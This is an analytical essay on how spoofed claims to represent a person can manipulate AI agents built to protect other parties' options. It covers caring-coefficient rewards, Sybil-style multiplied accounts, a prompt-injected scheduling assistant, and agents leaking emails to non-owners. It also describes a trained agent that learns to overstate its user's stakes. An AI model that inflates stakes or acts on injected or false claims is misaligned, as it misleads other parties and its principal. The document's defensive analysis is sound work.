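# False claims to represent a human, and how they exploit AI agents that protect other agents' options

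## Why a considerate agent protects another agent's options

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as booking rooms, buying goods or editing files, with little supervision. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. An agent that acts for a principal, or says it does, is a proxy. Proxies increasingly share servers, calendars and marketplaces with other agents, and when one agent takes something, the others can no longer have it.

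Some researchers design agents whose objective includes the effects of their actions on others' welfare or options. Such a considerate agent may stay out of another AI agent's way because a person depends on that agent. This gives an adversary a reason to invent a person, exaggerate what a real person has at stake, or pass one person off as many. How the fraud works depends on how considerate agents work, and they grew out of research on a simpler problem, the damage a machine can do while pursuing its goal.

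### Damage that the goal leaves out

Suppose a robot's task is to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. If its goal mentions only the box, the robot has no reason to go around the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues use this case in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) to explain why goals are hard to write. The designer has to specify both the task and everything the robot should leave alone, which nobody can list in full. Designers usually patch the goal each time they see something go wrong, but this doesn't prevent damage they haven't foreseen.

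A more general remedy is a side-effect penalty, an extra term in the agent's objective that lowers its score when it changes the world in unwelcome ways. "Unwelcome" is hard to define. One common approach discourages any step the agent cannot undo, but it penalizes breaking an egg for an omelette as much as setting the kitchen on fire. Krakovna and colleagues instead reward the agent for staying able to do other tasks later. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every future task that needs the vase, such as displaying flowers.

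But this version rewards the agent for taking food away from a human who is eating it, because eating the food would rule out every future task that involves it. Krakovna and colleagues remove that incentive by comparing the outcome with that of a default course of action, such as doing nothing. The agent then gets no credit for saving a future task that would have become impossible under the default.

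Even with the correction, the reward measures only what the agent itself could still do and leaves out the person eating. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead measures what other parties could still do. It builds on a 2016 remark by Dario Amodei and colleagues that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

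### A weight for each party

Their method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number received after each action. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. The value function, V(s), gives the total reward a party can expect from state s onward, given how that party behaves. If a walker loses 1 point per step and stands ten steps from the exit, the value of that position is −10. A discount factor, γ, can make later rewards count for less, but Alamdari and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, so it has no effect there.

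In their basic setting the considerate agent works alone until it finishes, and the others then act in whatever world it has left behind. While it works, it collects its own reward, r₁, multiplied by a weight, α₁. On the step that takes it from state s, by action a, to its final state s′, it also receives a share of everyone's prospects:

α₁·r₁(s, a, s′) + γ·Σᵢ αᵢ·Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ)·Vᵢⱼ(s′)

The inner sum accounts for the agent's uncertainty about what party i wants. The agent considers several candidate value functions, Vᵢ₁, Vᵢ₂ and so on, and gives each a probability P(Vᵢⱼ) of being the true one. Averaging over them gives party i's expected prospects in the final state. The outer sum multiplies each party's expected prospects by its caring coefficient, αᵢ, and adds the results. This coefficient is the weight that a considerate agent's objective gives to another party's reward. At 0, the agent ignores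 party i. As the coefficient rises, the agent accepts larger losses of its own, and imposes larger losses on third parties, to spare party i.

In an example of this effect, the considerate agent and two other parties want to walk from the same starting point to an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, a later restatement by the same Toronto group (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), names the other two Alice and Bob. Alice has a garden on the shortest route and loses 20 points if someone walks through it. The agent gives itself and Bob a coefficient of 1 each, and only Alice's coefficient changes.

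- At 0, the agent takes the shortest route, through the flowers.
- At 1, it takes the longer route around them.
- At 10, it pays 50 points to build a fence, which also forces Bob onto the longer route.

An agent with a high enough coefficient will spend 50 points on a fence to save Alice 20. The agent can spare Alice its own footsteps by taking a few extra steps to walk around, but the fence also keeps Bob out. If Alice loses 20 points with each crossing, keeping Bob out is worth 20 × 1 = 20 to an agent with a coefficient of 1, well short of the 50 points needed for the fence. With a coefficient of 10, it is worth 200, which is more than the fence and Bob's detour combined. The agent should start building once 20 times the coefficient exceeds 50 plus the number of extra steps Bob has to take. That number must be less than 20, because the agent made the same detour at a coefficient of 1. The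 agent should therefore start building at a coefficient somewhere between 2.5 and 3.5.

In the last case, Bob is worse off because he walks further when Alice's coefficient increases, even though he did nothing and his own coefficient did not change.

Under this reward the agent has a reason to help others as well as to avoid harming them, since it gains whenever they end up better off. Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that counts only losses. It pools all the possible value functions under a single coefficient, α₂, and compares each with its level in the starting state, s₀:

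α₁·r₁(s, a, s′) + γ·α₂·Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀))

The "min" takes the smaller of the two values. Suppose someone's prospects are at −10 when the agent begins. If the agent's work lowers them to −14, the agent loses 4 points before weighting. If its work raises them to −6, the smaller value is still −10, so the agent gains nothing.

In another of their examples, several parties take turns playing with a doll and leave it somewhere for the next. An agent with the first kind of reward moves the doll closer to most of the others, and one with a worst-case reward places it to suit whoever is furthest away. An agent that counts only losses leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would put one party at a disadvantage. This agent is harder to exploit for help, because it won't improve anyone's position beyond where they started, but it will still go out of its way to avoid making a party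 worse off. The starting state is also a crude baseline, because prospects can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. Alamdari and colleagues leave better baselines, such as the default course of action in Krakovna's work, to later research.

### Protecting what people want, or what they could do

A value function measures a party's welfare, meaning how well it will do by its own standards. To use one, an agent needs at least a rough idea of what the party wants. The agent can know much less and still protect the party's options, which are the things the party could do, whatever it turns out to want.

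Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, built a helper on this idea. It assists another agent, the leader, without any information about the leader's goal. Their simplest measure of choice counts the states the leader can reach within a set number of steps. A second measure uses entropy to account for how likely the leader is to end up in each state as well. The helper's only reward is the leader's score on such a measure.

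In one test, the leader stood on one side of a door with an apple on the other, and only the helper could work the door's switch. When the helper looked far enough ahead, it went to the switch and stayed there, and the leader got the apple, though apples were not part of the helper's reward. In a harder foraging game, the helper did about as well as one trained directly on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues explain this success with a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues: in environments with certain symmetries, the best course for most goals keeps more future states within reach.

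More options help with most goals, but not all. In a second test, the apple lay at the end of a dead end, where the leader would have few onward moves. A helper that looked only a short way ahead therefore blocked the entrance and kept the leader from the apple, its only goal. Looking further ahead fixed this case, but an agent can still raise a measure of someone's options while making them worse off.

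Alamdari and colleagues can also use options instead of value functions. The final bonus then depends on the probability that the next agent will be able to start its intended task. In their example, five other agents may need the key to a mail room, and the considerate agent has to leave it in one of three places. Two of the five can access the nearest place, four can access the next, and all five can access the furthest. The agent left the key in the nearest place with a coefficient of 1, in the next with 5, and in the furthest with 25. Alamdari and colleagues describe the coefficient here as a budget for inconvenience. Access for the fifth agent is worth one extra step of walking at a coefficient of 5 and five extra steps at 25.

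Newer work tends to focus on options, largely because goals are hard to know. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures a person's power by the range of possible goals the person could attain, because actual human goals change and nobody can reliably identify them. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define negative side effects directly by how they affect others' agency.

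An assistant that increases one person's options can reduce those of people its objective leaves out. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in small simulated grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions determine what happens next. The objective in effect gave no weight to the bystander's empowerment. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions, although nobody had designed it to be hostile. On the same layouts, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, so designers can help protect bystanders through their choice of objective.

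### Standing that comes from a person

The parties in these experiments are simulated stand-ins for people, or for agents in general. But a considerate agent working in a shared calendar or marketplace will mostly meet other AI agents, and it is not obvious why it should protect their options.

One possible reason is that AI agents matter in themselves. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake, independently of their usefulness to anyone else. They take no side in the open dispute over whether AI systems have any welfare to consider.

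The other reason holds even if AI systems have no welfare. People increasingly act through agents, so obstructing an agent can harm a person. Derivative standing is a claim to protection that an agent has only because a person's interests depend on it. Yang and colleagues describe a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms until the manager's colleagues can no longer arrange their own work. If one of those colleagues also books through an assistant, that assistant's request fails and the colleague has nowhere to meet.

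The garden equation can express this without any new term. Suppose Alice sends a robot to water her flowers and the considerate agent blocks the gate. Alice has a caring coefficient and the robot does not, but her prospects are worse in a state where the robot cannot get in. The robot's freedom to pass therefore counts exactly as much as it matters to Alice.

This reason for protecting an agent's options has limits. If Alice can easily water the flowers herself, blocking the robot takes little more than a few minutes of her time. Sending five robots to do the work of one does not give her five times as many flowers. And if the robot has stopped doing what she wants, stopping it may help her. The argument shows that obstructing an agent *can* harm a person, but how much harm it does depends on facts about that person.

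In the equation, a considerate agent considers Alice directly, because the coefficient belongs to her. In practice, it has to consider her through the robot, because the robot is at the gate and Alice is somewhere else. Often its only evidence that she exists, or that the flowers are hers, is what the robot tells it.

Current AI models already make concessions to other agents. Cassel and colleagues tested five models in seven settings, including a shared computing queue where a second agent could make no progress unless the first gave up some of its own jobs. Across the settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard for the other agent 38% of the time, and the other four models 27% to 32%. Cassel and colleagues caution that a model might share from habit or a general urge to be helpful, and their experiments do not establish that models think about the people behind the other agents.

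People can still lose out when other agents treat their agents unfavourably. In a procurement setting, Claude Opus 4.8 gave resources to a peer in 51% of runs when the peer was GPT-5.5 labelled as another Opus 4.8, but in only 15% when it was an Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Cassel and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a lender whose agent favours some customers' agents in the same way. The other customers would get less credit because of the software they had sent to negotiate. This complaint about fairness to people makes sense only if treatment of an agent can count as treatment of its principal.

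### The same access as the human

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, reach a similar idea from a dispute over website access. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which routes over 16% of global internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default. Bandara and colleagues object that a site that blocks all automated visitors treats a paying subscriber's assistant like a malicious scraper. Under their "agent-as-human-proxy principle", an agent acting for a human user should have the same presumption of access as that human, "no more, no less."

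Under this principle, an anonymous person may browse freely, so that person's agent may too. A subscriber's agent may read what the subscriber has paid for. A person who may not copy a million pages for resale may not send an agent to do it either. The principle does not cover activities that no single human does at a comparable scale or in a comparable way. Bandara and colleagues name two, which need separate rules: collecting content to train commercial AI models, and gathering it on behalf of many users at once.

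The principle concerns access to websites, which is much narrower than welfare or options in general. But it has the same structure as derivative standing, in that the agent's entitlement comes from the human, who also sets its upper limit.

In return, Bandara and colleagues want the agent to declare whom it represents, at what scale and for what purpose, in extra lines of the request it sends to a website. One line names the software, another gives its relation to the human (anonymous, authenticated or subscribed), and a third gives a purpose from a fixed list, such as personal use, research or training. Of the other two, one contains a token that links the agent to the user's existing account, and the other states how heavily the agent expects to use the site. Bandara and colleagues don't require proof of full identity, which would take away users' privacy. They also want operators to sign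 the declarations cryptographically, but admit that an operator with its own signing key can still sign a false statement of purpose.

### What these methods take as given

All of this work assumes that someone has already settled whom the agent should consider. Franzmeyer and colleagues choose the leader before the helper starts learning, so the helper doesn't need to know the leader's goals, but it also never has to work out whether there is a leader. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the user and the bystander are in the grid from the start. Alamdari and colleagues allow for an unknown number of parties, but only by giving the agent a set of possible value functions and their probabilities. They say they have not addressed how to obtain a realistic set. They suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and warn that a designer with the wrong information may believe a policy sustains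 people's wellbeing when it does not.

The numbers are also hard to compare, because different parties may gain and lose reward on very different scales. A loss of 20 points may not harm Alice and Bob equally. A designer could try to correct for this with the caring coefficients, but Alamdari and colleagues concede that suitable values may be difficult to find.

The other parties in these models are also passive in that they follow fixed policies and do not adapt to the considerate agent. Alice cannot claim that her flowers are worth 200 points in order to get a fence. She could do so if the agent had to rely on proxies to learn who is present and what each person wants, and someone with no garden could make the same claim.

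## What a claim to represent someone asserts, and how each part can be false

When a robot at Alice's gate asks a considerate agent to leave the path clear, it makes a proxy claim, a statement that an agent acts for a given person, in a given matter, with given authority and stakes. The considerate agent deciding whether to act on the claim is the relying agent. The claim may be as short as "I'm here to water Alice's flowers", but the relying agent has to accept five separate statements before it has a reason to step aside.

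A proxy claim has five parts, and each can be false in its own way. A spoofed claim is a proxy claim that is made to gain protection and is false in at least one part.

- **The person exists.** In a fabricated claim, there is no such person. A bot asks other agents to leave a clinic's last appointment free for a patient it has made up.
- **The person appointed this agent.** In an unauthorised claim, the person is real but never asked for the agent's help. A ticket tout's bot finds a fan's name online and asks other buyers' agents to leave a seat for her.
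- **The appointment covers this matter and is still in force.** A man asks his assistant to book one dental appointment, and it reserves every Tuesday morning for a year; its claim to those mornings is overextended. A travel bot that keeps holding hotel rooms for a client who dismissed it last month is making an expired claim.
- **The person would lose the stated amount if the agent's options closed.** In an inflated claim, the loss is smaller. A student's agent says that losing its place in a computing queue would cost her her degree, when the job could just as well run tomorrow.
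- **The relying agent has not already counted this person through another agent.** In a multiplied claim, it has. A collector sends forty bots to a sale of rare shoes, and each asks for a pair on behalf of "a customer".

If the person is invented, every part of the claim is false, because someone who doesn't exist can't have appointed anyone and has nothing to lose. A claim about a real person can be false in one part and true in the rest. For example, the fan may badly want to see the concert, and the travel bot's former client may still need a hotel.

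The false versions distort the relying agent's reasoning in different ways. A fabricated claim adds a party to the weighted sum in the garden equation, a multiplied claim adds the same party several times, and an inflated claim exaggerates how much one party's prospects depend on what the relying agent does. In unauthorised, overextended and expired claims, the person's interests may be described correctly but attached to the wrong agent or request. The person named may then be the one who suffers, as when the tout gets the seat the fan hoped to buy.

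A proxy can exaggerate what a person stands to lose even if it states every price correctly. Alice's loss from keeping the robot out is the difference between what happens to her if it gets in and what happens if it doesn't. Suppose her flowers are worth $500 and she could water them herself in ten minutes. A robot that says she will lose $500 if it is kept out overstates her loss, which is only the ten minutes she would spend watering.

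Multiplication can be even harder to attribute to any one agent. Each of the collector's forty bots can truthfully say that it acts for a customer. The error occurs when the relying agent counts them as forty different customers. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities to pose as many parties. A person can honestly use several agents. Alice may use one for her garden and another for her groceries, and each may have a different loss to report. The claim is multiplied when two agents present a single loss as though two people would bear it.

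### Accounts and people on Moltbook

The number of agents can be a very poor guide to the number of people behind them. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz then discovered that anyone could read and edit Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents.

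The site didn't limit how quickly anyone could register agents, so a simple loop could create millions. It also had no way to tell an AI agent from a person running a script. Gal Nagli, one of the Wiz researchers, said he had told his own agent to register 1 million accounts (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). If the 1.5 million agents included those accounts, his agent had created two-thirds of them, and the other owners had about 30 each.

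Even the 17,000 figure counts owner records rather than people. According to Wiz, the records held an email address and a name and handle from the social network X, and one person can have several of each. Tran (2026) warns in *Lessons from Moltbook* that a few operators can make a site like this appear to have more independent participants than it does.

A relying agent that assumed each Moltbook account belonged to a different person would have given the average owner 88 times the weight of someone with one agent. But Wiz studied registration and security, and its findings include no case of an agent giving something up for the sake of another agent's owner. Running 88 agents also isn't a spoofed claim unless someone presents them as the agents of 88 people.

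### Protection without obedience

In a better-known fraud, an outsider pretends to be the agent's owner and gives it orders. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, say AI agents are vulnerable partly because they cannot cryptographically verify who their legitimate user is, and because they process a stranger's text in the same stream as the user's instructions. They cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data, such as bank account details and medical records, after someone other than the owner framed the request as urgent. One common defence is to train models to rank instructions by source, so that an owner's order overrides a stranger's.

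Ranking instructions does little against a spoofed proxy claim, because the claim need not contain an instruction. It contains false information about who would be hurt, and the relying agent's own objective leads it to act on that information. A train passenger who would never hand her wallet to a stranger may still give up her seat when he says that his elderly mother is about to board. Similarly, an agent that rejects every order from outsiders can still be deceived by a claim about an invented patient. If it ignored everything outsiders told it, it would be safe from this fraud, but it could no longer consider people it learns about only through their agents.

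An impostor who passes for the owner can make the agent do anything it is able and willing to do for its owner, while a false proxy can get only what a considerate agent would give up for a person with the claimed stake. That can still be a lot, as with the fence around Alice's garden.

Claims involving the agent's owner also need different checks from claims to represent a stranger. An agent usually has some history with its owner, such as an account, a password or a record of past requests, and can check a suspicious message against it. But it may never have heard of the stranger someone claims to represent.

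### Four hard cases

Suppose a reseller pays Dana $10 to sign up an agent that will queue for concert tickets, which he plans to resell. Dana exists, she appointed the agent, and the appointment covers the queue. If the agent says she will miss a concert she wants to see, the claim is inflated, because she can lose only her fee. If the reseller has paid fifty people to do this, the claims are also multiplied, because all fifty serve the same interest, his profit. But if Dana's agent said only that she stood to lose $10, and no other agent claimed the same $10, its claim would be true. The false stake and the repeated count therefore make the claim spoofed, and proof that Dana is a real person would reveal neither.

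A real assistant can also come under an attacker's control. Suppose Ben's scheduling assistant reads a document containing an attacker's hidden instructions and starts reserving rooms that the attacker wants. Ben did appoint the assistant, but he never authorised these reservations, so the claim is overextended. Ben may even have a stake in somebody stopping the assistant. The assistant need not intend to deceive anyone, so the words "made to gain protection" have to cover the purpose of whoever caused the false claim as well as that of the agent that delivered it.

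An attacker can get a similar result without tampering with the assistant. The Moltbook database exposed the secret keys that agents used to log in, and Wiz found that an outsider could use them to post as any agent on the site. A proxy claim posted that way would be unauthorised, because it would come from someone the owner never appointed.

A person may not know that an agent acts for them. A daughter might set up an agent to follow up on her father's prescriptions and not tell him. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from the standard summary of US agency law, defines agency as a relationship that both sides agree to. By that definition the father has appointed nobody, so the agent makes an unauthorised claim if it says he has. He could approve its actions afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. But under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*,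 a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, this requires a conscious decision with full knowledge of the relevant events, so his silence is not approval if he has never heard of the agent.

Yet the father needs his medicine whether or not he appointed anyone. The agent could truthfully say that the daughter appointed it and that her father's health depends on the prescription, and a considerate agent that heard this would have a reason to protect his access to it. Some people cannot appoint an agent, and the law or a court authorizes someone else to act for them. UNIDROIT's *Authority of Agents*, an intergovernmental body's model rules for commercial contracts, excludes such cases because the relationship is not voluntary. A relying agent cannot exclude them as easily, so for a child or an incapacitated adult, "the person appointed this agent" has to include appointment by someone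 entitled to act for that person.

Finally, an honest agent may overestimate what its user has at stake. Suppose it reports that a delay will cost her $400, when the true figure is $50. The agent made this false statement to gain protection, so a literal reading of the definition would count it as spoofed. The definition is more useful if it covers only claims that were falsified in order to gain protection. In a single case, an honest mistake harms the relying agent as much as a lie would. Over many claims, though, honest estimates may be too low as often as too high, while someone inflating a stake has a reason only to overstate it.

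This distinction is less clear for trained agents. Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever its user gets served, and the agent learns to report higher stakes than its user has. Nobody decided to lie, but the figures are false because false figures win protection, so under the narrower reading these claims are spoofed too.

### The agent's own word in law

People have long claimed to act for others without permission, and agency law has rules about who bears the resulting loss. Generally, someone who acts without authority does not bind the person they claim to represent. If a man with no connection to Alice sells her garden in her name, Alice still owns it.

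The main exception is apparent authority. Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent can bind a principal without real permission if the other party reasonably believes the agent has it and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". A manifestation is something the principal says or does that conveys consent, so the agent's own statements do not count. As a New York appeals court wrote, "The agent cannot by his own acts imbue himself with apparent authority" (reported in the New York Appellate Digest, *Criteria for "Apparent Authority" to Enter a Binding Contract*, 2014).

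Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), a teaching text, illustrates the rule with a petrol station. The owner, Richard, has authorised his employee Paul to sell petrol but not air fresheners. If Richard tells a customer that Paul can help with anything she needs, and Paul sells her two air fresheners, the sale probably binds Richard. Jake does not work there but has bought the station's uniform online. If he wears it and sells air fresheners to a customer, she reasonably believes that he can sell for Richard, but the sale does not bind Richard because he did nothing to cause that belief.

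The same issue arises when someone makes the claim by signing an electronic form. In *Justin Gayles et al. vs. Sky Zone*, a New Jersey case, a trampoline park required adults to sign an electronic waiver before children could enter. Anyone signing for a child had to certify that they were the parent or guardian, or had power of attorney from the parent. One adult signed for somebody else's child, who then broke a leg. The park argued that the waiver bound the child's parent under the doctrine of apparent authority, because it had reasonably believed that the signer could act for the parent. The appeals court ruled that, on the evidence so far, the park was not entitled as a matter of law to rely on that doctrine.

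This carries over well to software as a rule about evidence. A relying agent can ask whether its belief that Alice sent the robot traces back to anything Alice did. A notice on Alice's own website might meet that test, but the robot's message does not, however detailed or polite it is.

A company's chatbot often has a clear link to the company it represents, because the company has put the chatbot on its site. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science and Technology Law, says the branded interface and official customer-service role give customers reason to trust what such a bot promises. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot said (Desai and Riedl, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2026). A bot that comes from elsewhere and names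 a stranger as its principal has no such link to her.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether, when a bot presents a digital credential, this could legally count as a representation by the principal, especially if the credential misstates the authority the principal granted.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under the Restatement, a principal can dismiss an agent by telling it so, but the apparent authority continues until outsiders can no longer reasonably believe the agent is still authorised. A principal who tells nobody else about the dismissal may therefore still have to honour the agent's deals. An expired claim can look exactly like a valid one to an agent relying on it, even when the original evidence for it came from the principal.

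But the doctrine covers only part of a proxy claim. It determines whether a principal must honour a deal, so it deals with who appointed the agent and for what. It does not help establish how much Alice would lose, or whether another robot has already spoken for her. As the father's prescription shows, someone can still be hurt even if the agent has no authority.

### The warranty of authority

Agency law also gives the deceived party a claim against the false agent. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, someone who purports to make a contract for another person gives an implied warranty of authority, which is a promise that they have the power to bind that person. If they don't, they generally owe the other party damages.

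UNIDROIT's model rules are similar. In one of their examples, an agent sells a cargo of oil without the owner's permission, and the owner refuses to approve the sale. The buyer can recover from the agent the difference between the contract price and the current market price. The agent is not liable if the owner approves the deal afterwards, or if the buyer knew or should have known that the agent lacked authority. The rules make no exception for honest mistakes by the agent.

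The warranty deters human agents because they have something to lose. An AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom at stake, as Cheong and colleagues point out, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. Kolt (2026) questions more broadly whether incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. The software may not even be an agent in law. Kleinberger's (2011) textbook on agency states that a computer program cannot be one, even when it serves as an intermediary.

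A court would therefore have to look for a person or company behind the program, such as its user or developer. That may work for a business with a known address, but it is least likely to work for the claims that most need deterring, because someone who invents a principal also has good reason to hide their own name.

Desai and Riedl explain that when a human agent keeps the principal's name secret, the law makes the agent a party to the contract, because the other side cannot judge whether an unknown principal will perform and so relies on the agent as well. An anonymous bot gives the other side nothing comparable to rely on. Riedl and Desai's earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), argues that AI agents used in commerce should disclose their principals, since computer science has paid little attention to what outsiders need to know about them.

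The usual measure of damages also fits deference badly. In UNIDROIT's version, compensation puts the deceived party where it would have been if the supposed agent had really had authority. The oil buyer, for example, would have had cheap oil. But suppose a relying agent gives up a meeting room, for nothing, to a proxy whose principal does not exist. The relying agent would also have given up the room if the claim had been true, so by that measure its owner has lost nothing. Yet the room went to a fraud when somebody else could have used it. Compensating for that harm would take a different rule, such as repayment of whatever the false claim caused the relying agent to give up.

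Desai and Riedl observe that agency law depends on agents behaving well and fearing liability, which leaves room for error and misconduct. Software can instead require proof of who the principal is and what the agent may do before dealing with the agent. But according to Blycha and colleagues, current protocols can establish only that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, not whether anyone validly granted it legal authority or who is responsible for what it does.

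## Why unchecked claims attract false ones

A relying agent that takes proxies at their word gives people a reason to lie to it. The argument rests on four premises:

1. A considerate agent gives weight to the people whom other agents claim to represent.
2. This weight changes what the agent does, to the claimant's advantage.
3. Making a claim costs nothing.
4. Nobody punishes a false claim.

If all four are true, a false claim can bring a benefit with no downside, so anyone who wants the benefit has a reason to make one. False claims then multiply until believing claims does the relying agent more harm than it prevents for real people. The agent is then better off ignoring claims altogether, which leaves people with genuine claims unprotected.

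A critic could object that liars face penalties or lose their reputations, or that few people would bother to lie. How much these objections matter depends on how much a liar can gain from a false claim and how much the agent that believes it loses. An experiment in *Be Considerate* gives numbers for both.

### One key and two agents

Alamdari and colleagues built a small grid world, inspired by the game Minecraft, in which two agents each have to make a box and leave. Each agent needs wood, a hammer and the key to a factory, but there is only one key. Both agents lose a point for every step. The second agent follows a fixed routine. If the key is missing, it collects its other materials and waits for the first agent to return the key.

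The first agent counts its own reward in full, and its best course of action depends on its caring coefficient for the second agent:

| What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Caring coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | Below 1/90 |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | Between 1/90 and 1 |
| Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | Above 1 |

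Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 point and raises the second agent's by 90, mostly because an agent that never makes its box loses 100 points. Returning it is therefore worthwhile for the first agent once the coefficient exceeds 1/90. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 more points and raises the second's by only 8, so it is worthwhile only when the coefficient exceeds 1. The combined reward stays at −58, and the wait shifts from one agent to the other.

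The following example goes beyond the work of Alamdari and colleagues, whose experiment contained no false claims. Suppose the second agent has no standing of its own but says it is making the box for a person. Let p be the chance that the claim is true, and w the weight the first agent would give the person if it is. A false claim deserves no weight, so the effective caring coefficient is p × w.

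If w is 1, the first agent cares about a stranger's reward as much as its own and should return the key whenever p is above 1/90. If 20 false claimants turn up for every genuine one, p is 1/21, and the agent should still return the key every time. It gives up 21 points, 1 per claimant, to spare one real person a loss of 90. At 89 false claimants per genuine one, it gives up 90 points to prevent a loss of 90, so neither choice is better. With more than 89, it should keep the key.

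The objection that adversaries are rare is therefore a good one when considering a claim takes little effort and the person has a lot to lose, because the agent can then tolerate dozens of false claimants for each genuine one. It can tolerate far fewer when it decides who goes first. At w = 1, any doubt makes it refuse, and even at w = 2 it can tolerate only one false claimant per genuine one.

If there are enough adversaries to pass the limit of 89, the outcome depends on how much a liar loses by making a claim. Suppose a false claimant also gains 90 points from getting the key, and loses 0.9 points for each claim it makes. Lying is then worthwhile as long as the agent returns the key more than one time in a hundred. The agent cannot keep returning it every time, because false claims would increase until they outnumbered genuine ones by more than 89 to 1. If it always refused, the liars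 would give up, and the remaining claims would be worth believing again. The two sides balance when the agent returns the key one time in a hundred, so genuine claimants go without it the other 99 times. If liars lost half as many points per claim, genuine claimants would get the key half as often, and if liars lost nothing, genuine claimants would never get it.

### Claims for more people

The claimant can also ask for more than one person's weight. If it says ten people need the box and the agent gives each a weight of 1, then w is 10, and the claimant wins first use of the key once p exceeds 0.1.

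It can get the same result by opening ten accounts, each claiming to act for a different person who needs the box. If the agent gives each account an 11% chance of telling the truth, their combined weight is 10 × 0.11 = 1.1, which is again enough for first use. A single account with the same credibility would get the key back afterwards but would not go first. Even if one operator runs all ten accounts, so that the claims are either all true or all false, the expected number of real people is still 1.1. The only protection is for the agent to notice that the accounts resemble each other and lower its estimate of p.

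*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent with many identities can saturate any process that uses the number of agents as a signal. Adding up weights is one such process.

A claimant who lacks credibility may try to make up for it by claiming more. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring the philosopher Pascal ten times the contents of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over today. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal sensibly replies that the larger promise is less believable, because the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

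The mugger then says he has magical powers and can deliver any amount of happiness. Pascal gives this a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one, so the expected gain is nearly 100 days. Pascal finds no error in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

The mugger raises w faster than p falls. Peter Baumann replies that Pascal's doubt should grow with the size of the promise, as it did when the mugger offered money. If p falls at least as fast as w rises, the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the same magic would produce any amount, so the chance that he delivers depends on whether he has magic and hardly at all on how much he promises. The same can be true of ordinary proxy claims. Once a relying agent accepts that a message comes from a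 hospital, it has little more reason to doubt a claim of 10,000 patients than a claim of 1,000.

Another way to make doubt grow with the size of a claim is the "leverage penalty", proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. It lowers the claim's initial probability in proportion to the number of people the listener could supposedly affect, because very few people are ever in a position to decide the fate of so many. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", explains in his essay *Pascal's Muggle* that the importance of the mugger's claim then depends on the evidence for it and no longer on the number he names. However, someone who applies the penalty may have to reject a true claim despite overwhelming evidence. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears a burning hole in the sky, and the listener still refuses to believe that the mugger can save so many lives.

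Yudkowsky's case involves numbers far larger than the count of atoms in the observable universe, while a proxy cannot plausibly claim to represent more people than exist. But that limit alone gives little protection. In the key illustration, an agent that claimed to act for all eight billion people alive would win first use at any credibility above 1 in eight billion. A penalty for size would prevent this, but an honest hospital would then need much stronger evidence than a single patient before it got any extra weight.

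### Rules that protect the worst-off

Under a worst-case reward, a considerate agent protects only whoever would be worst off. Alamdari and colleagues give two such rewards. One uses the lowest value among all the value functions that have any chance of being correct:

α₁·r₁(s, a, s′) + γ·α₂·min V(s′), over every V with P(V) > 0

The other takes the weighted expected prospects that the garden equation adds up and uses only the lowest:

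α₁·r₁(s, a, s′) + γ·minᵢ αᵢ·Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ)·Vᵢⱼ(s′)

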